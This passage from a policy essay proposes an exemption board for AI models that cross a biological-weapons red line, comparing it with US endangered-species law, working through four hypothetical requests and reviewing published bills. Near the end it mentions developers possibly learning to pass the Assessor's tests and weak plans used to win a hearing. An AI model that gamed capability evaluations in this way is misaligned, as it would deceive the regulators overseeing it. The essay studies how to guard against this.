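| Conditions | Named users, a secure site, an inspector and a payment into an independent fund | The Grayrocks companies paid into a trust for the cranes |
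| Expiry | Twelve months at most | The Gulf exemption lasts as long as the drilling |
| Security requests | A judge must approve, and the minister cannot renew on the same facts | The Committee had no power to refuse Pete Hegseth |
| Court review | One court, with 60 days to rule; exemptions wait for the ruling | Gulf litigants spent nearly eight months on which court to use |
| Reporting | Every application and vote within a week, and a yearly count of plans reviewed, changed and refused | The 2026 meeting notice did not mention national security |

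The prohibition applies to everyone, whatever their size. Other proposals use computing-power thresholds. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted mandatory testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer also earned or spent enough on AI. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would start at 10²⁶. These thresholds are a practical way to decide who must seek clearance before training, but a small model trained mainly on biological data could be dangerous and fall below both. The clearance rules should therefore also cover smaller models trained on large amounts of biological data.

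The Assessor is a public agency, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another framework from June, argues that government-run assessment could be faster while there are only about five leading laboratories.

### A ten-week calendar

Suppose a developer releases four models in seven weeks. The four stages of an exemption under US endangered species law can take 280 days, or 40 weeks. At the same pace, the developer would release about 23 models before the vote.

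This overstates the problem, since few of those models would cross a red line and a vaccine laboratory does not always need the newest one. Still, a board that took 40 weeks would often rule on a system its developer no longer maintained. The sample calendar takes 70 days, during which about six models would be released at that pace.

| Stage | Species law | Sample clause | What the cut costs |
|---|---|---|---|
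| Time to apply after the finding | 90 days | 14 days | Applicants have little time to look for a compromise, as the Grayrocks parties did |
| Check that the application is valid | 20 days | 7 days | Staff will miss some breaches of the clearance rules, so the board must check again |
| Hearing and report | 140 days | 42 days | Opponents have perhaps two weeks to find experts with security clearance |
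| Vote | 30 days | 7 days | Members cannot ask for new evidence |
| Total | 280 days | 70 days | |

The cut to the hearing does the most harm. METR's outside study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than the whole sample calendar, so the hearing has to rely mainly on tests from the Assessor's original review. The law should pay for the opponents' experts and keep a list of people who already have clearance. Otherwise, the developer would have a year to prepare and its opponents only two weeks.

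A short deadline is safe only if a request is refused when the board hasn't decided in time. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the June framework would let developers release a model if CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, did not finish its evaluation in time. The requirement would then be effective only if the centre had enough staff. Under paragraph 4 of the sample clause, an understaffed board delays applicants instead, which gives AI companies a reason to lobby for a bigger budget for the board.

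A lawsuit would add up to 74 days, 14 to file and 60 for the ruling, bringing the total to as many as 144. The Endangered Species Act allows 90 days to file and sets no deadline for the ruling. New models may come out during that time, so the clause could let an exemption holder switch to a newer version after a seven-day retest, if the new version gives novices no more help than the old one. The switch should not change the purpose, the users or the site, because the board would not have examined the new version's other abilities.

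The four requests that follow are invented, including their dates and votes.

### A developer that has already paid

A company trains a general science model under a plan that the Assessor approved. Halfway through training, novices using the model complete fewer than 50 of the 100 steps in a harmless substitute procedure, below the threshold of 60. With the finished model they complete 66, and on 1 March 2027 the Assessor finds that the model crosses the line.

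The company applies on 15 March. Paragraph 6 rules out a public release, so it asks to sell the model to 2,000 screened business customers. It cites the $412 million it has spent and the $690 million in benefits it expects, most of them from sales. Its application also includes letters from three hospitals that want help summarising medical research.

At the hearing, the Assessor's witnesses show that lawful models summarise research nearly as well. Members must ignore the money spent and the revenue, so they have almost nothing to weigh in the company's favour. On 10 May the board refuses the exemption by six votes to one.

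The clause handles this request, but the Assessor had approved the plan that produced the model. An occasional surprise of this kind is normal. If it happens several times in a year, either the Assessor's forecasts are poor or developers have learned that a weak plan at least gets them a hearing. The yearly report should therefore list every model that passed review before training and failed afterwards.

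Applicants could also exploit the clause by attaching a token public purpose to a commercial product. If the board starts to accept such applications, most of the users named in its exemptions will be customers with no part in the public work.

### A developer that points to a rival

In early September 2027 a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a model that gets novices through 80 steps. On 13 September the Assessor finds that a domestic company's new model also crosses the line. The company applies for an exemption on 27 September, arguing that its model can do little extra harm because anyone can now download the foreign one. It asks to sell the model to the public or, if that is refused, to supply it to twelve laboratories that work on treatments.

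By 4 October the board's staff have rejected the request for public sale, which paragraph 6 forbids. The Assessor has tested the foreign model and confirmed the rival's score. That strengthens the laboratories' case, because attackers may already have the foreign model. But the laboratories could also ask to run that model in a sealed facility instead, so the company has to prove that its own model is better for this work. In a blind trial, the company's model suggests treatments that succeed about twice as often as the foreign model's. On 22 November the board votes five to two to approve access for the twelve laboratories for six months.

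The fixed date in paragraph 2 matters here because, if the Assessor instead compared each model with whatever was public at the time, one foreign release would raise the baseline and make similar domestic models lawful without a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill has a similar gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's published model has made that help public. The same definition separately excludes information available from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that the drafters did not want one AI model's release to exempt another. A court might have to reconcile the two phrases.

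The process is weakest when a rival does not publish its model's weights, because the Assessor cannot test the model. The board would then have to rely on intelligence reports, or on claims by a company that gains from alarming the board. The process is failing if the board cites a rival's model that no independent party has tested.

A government might also want to leave the treaty that underlies the red line. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside such a treaty that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he recommends that a state give four months' notice before it withdraws. The sample board would finish in ten weeks, so a government would have good reason to try for an exemption first. But if someone challenged the exemption in court,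 the process could outlast the notice period by about three weeks. In choosing four months, Finke assumes that data centres will not be built any faster and that the treaty's members cannot see the project coming.

### A health agency that wants a vaccine

On 10 January 2028 a public health agency asks to use a prohibited model against a new respiratory virus. The model belongs to a company that designs defences against engineered pathogens, and the agency would run it in its own sealed laboratory with 40 named staff. The agency applies to the board and to the judge on the same day.

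The judge approves urgent use on 13 January, after hearing a lawyer argue against it. The order runs until 9 April. The judge should apply the test in the species law's disaster clause (reproduced by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service), which requires an emergency that "does not allow the ordinary procedures". The agency meets this test because the board cannot be expected to vote before 6 March, eight weeks after the application.

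The board votes on 6 March and grants a twelve-month exemption by seven votes to none. The safest alternative, a lawful design tool, would probably have taken five months longer to produce a vaccine candidate.

An opponent then files a challenge on 20 March, the last permitted day, and the court has until 19 May to rule. The exemption cannot take effect until the court rules, but the urgent order ends on 9 April. The agency could lose access to the model for 40 days in the middle of an outbreak, although a judge and all seven members had approved its use.

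Letting the court extend an urgent order while it considers a challenge to an exemption the board has granted would fix this. It adds little risk, because the agency can shut the model down if it loses the case. An automatic delay makes more sense where an exemption sends the model to outside laboratories, because it would be harder for the government to recover every copy.

Success will also tempt the agency to keep the model for later outbreaks, with more staff and contractors using it each time. The warning sign would be a user list that grows at every renewal while the stated need stays the same.

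### A defence ministry that declares necessity

On 5 June 2028 a defence minister signs a statement that national security requires the ministry and its contractors to have access to "all advanced biological AI models" for as long as the threat lasts. In it, the minister cites an intelligence report about a hostile state's laboratory and warns, as Hegseth did about the Gulf, that lawsuits might interrupt the work.

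The judge hears the ministry and the opposing lawyer in private. On 9 June the judge rejects the request for all models, the request for contractor access and the argument about lawsuits. But the intelligence report supports a narrower use, so the judge allows 60 named staff to run one model in one sealed laboratory. The order runs from the date of the minister's signature and expires on 3 September.

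The ministry needs a board decision before then. The board can take 56 days to decide on an application, so the latest safe date to apply is 9 July. The ministry applies on 3 July and the board votes on 28 August. The minister has no vote, and no member comes from the ministry. Four members vote for the exemption and three against, so it fails, one vote short of the five it needs. The three opponents doubt that the ministry needs its own laboratory, because the health agency already has an approved one that could do the work under the ministry's direction. The ministry must shut the model down by 3 September.

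Some readers will think this outcome is wrong because a majority of the board believed the ministry. Under the five-vote rule, the board will sometimes refuse a good request, and a country at war might not tolerate that. The ministry can apply again with evidence that the health agency's laboratory is too slow or insecure.

Enforcement is the larger weakness. People outside the ministry may not know whether its staff shut the model down, so the independent inspector must have the right to enter the laboratory and report to the judge. Early signs of failure would be a second urgent order for the same threat, described in new words, or several years in which the judge never refuses or narrows a request.

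### How published drafts handle waivers

The closest published draft of a red line with an exemption process is the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. Only the rule on autonomous weapons can be waived.

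The Secretary of Defense must sign the waiver personally, and it lasts up to a year. The Secretary must certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the system is no more likely to defy its commander's intent than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. The Secretary must send Congress the certification within five days, along with the test results, the area of use and the safeguards. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. If the system changes substantially, the Secretary must notify Congress again.

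Several of these terms are worth copying, especially the new notice after a change. The comparison with human error is a firmer test than "clearly outweigh", but it measures only the rate of error, so a system can pass while making more errors in total. Suppose trained operators make 2 errors in every 100 decisions and an autonomous system makes 1. If the operators would have made 500 decisions and the system makes 10,000, the errors rise from 10 to 100.

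The sample clause is stricter than Slotkin's bill about who decides. Under the bill, the official who wants the weapon grants the waiver, with no limit on the number of renewals. Congress learns of the waiver afterwards and would have to pass a law to stop it. The Secretary does not have to consider alternatives.

The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a different text for the annual defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It would flatly ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses. An AI exemption board should keep one too, because a near miss is a good reason to suspend an exemption.

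Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would give Congress earlier warning. Her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026) describes 15 days' notice before the military uses a high-consequence system, or notice up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Fifteen days is enough time for legislators to question officials, but rarely enough to pass a law.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has much looser exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but the treaty's technical body could authorise larger ones for safety tests, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. The United States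 and China could each veto an exception, but the draft does not require the director-general to make any specific findings. Under these terms, the health agency would get a quick answer, but its opponents would have no record to challenge. The draft handles emergencies better, because urgent changes to its limits lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approves them.

Other bills do not address exemptions. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban with prison terms of up to 20 years and lists no exemption. Anyone with a good reason to cross that line would need a new law.

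The FRONTIER Act instead makes the weighing part of its ordinary standard, under which a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company with the $412 million model could make that case to the private assessor it had hired, with no public hearing or vote. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the defence ministry's request might never arise. A country with such a law could therefore report that it had granted no exemptions.

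### Signs that the process is failing

A legislature should look for the following signs in the yearly report, and in what the report leaves out:

- **An exemption that nobody applied for.** Without an applicant, as in the Gulf, nobody has to explain why a safer course would not do.
- **Blanket scope.** An AI exemption that names a class of models, or "successor systems", has the same fault as the Gulf order.
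- **Missing records.** A notice that does not give the legal ground, a vote without published reasons, or a year with no reported private contacts should prompt questions. A complete absence of contact between ministers and large AI companies is hard to believe.
- **A board that looks for work.** The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the Gulf meeting followed a presidential order for the Committee to convene at least every quarter.
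- **Temporary members.** One of the six officials who signed the Gulf order, as the Department of the Interior's notice shows, was only the acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. If a president can fill an AI board with acting members, the need for Senate confirmation protects very little.
- **Fear of judges as the reason.** A request that cites possible lawsuits instead of a present need is an attempt to escape review.
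- **Findings that stop.** If the Assessor finds no crossings for a year while models keep improving, developers may have learned how to pass the tests.

The board cannot be the only body that watches for these signs, because some of them concern its own conduct. A national audit office could check the records every year and publish what it finds. The law could also suspend new exemptions automatically if the yearly report is more than 30 days late, which would give both applicants and the board a reason to want it finished.
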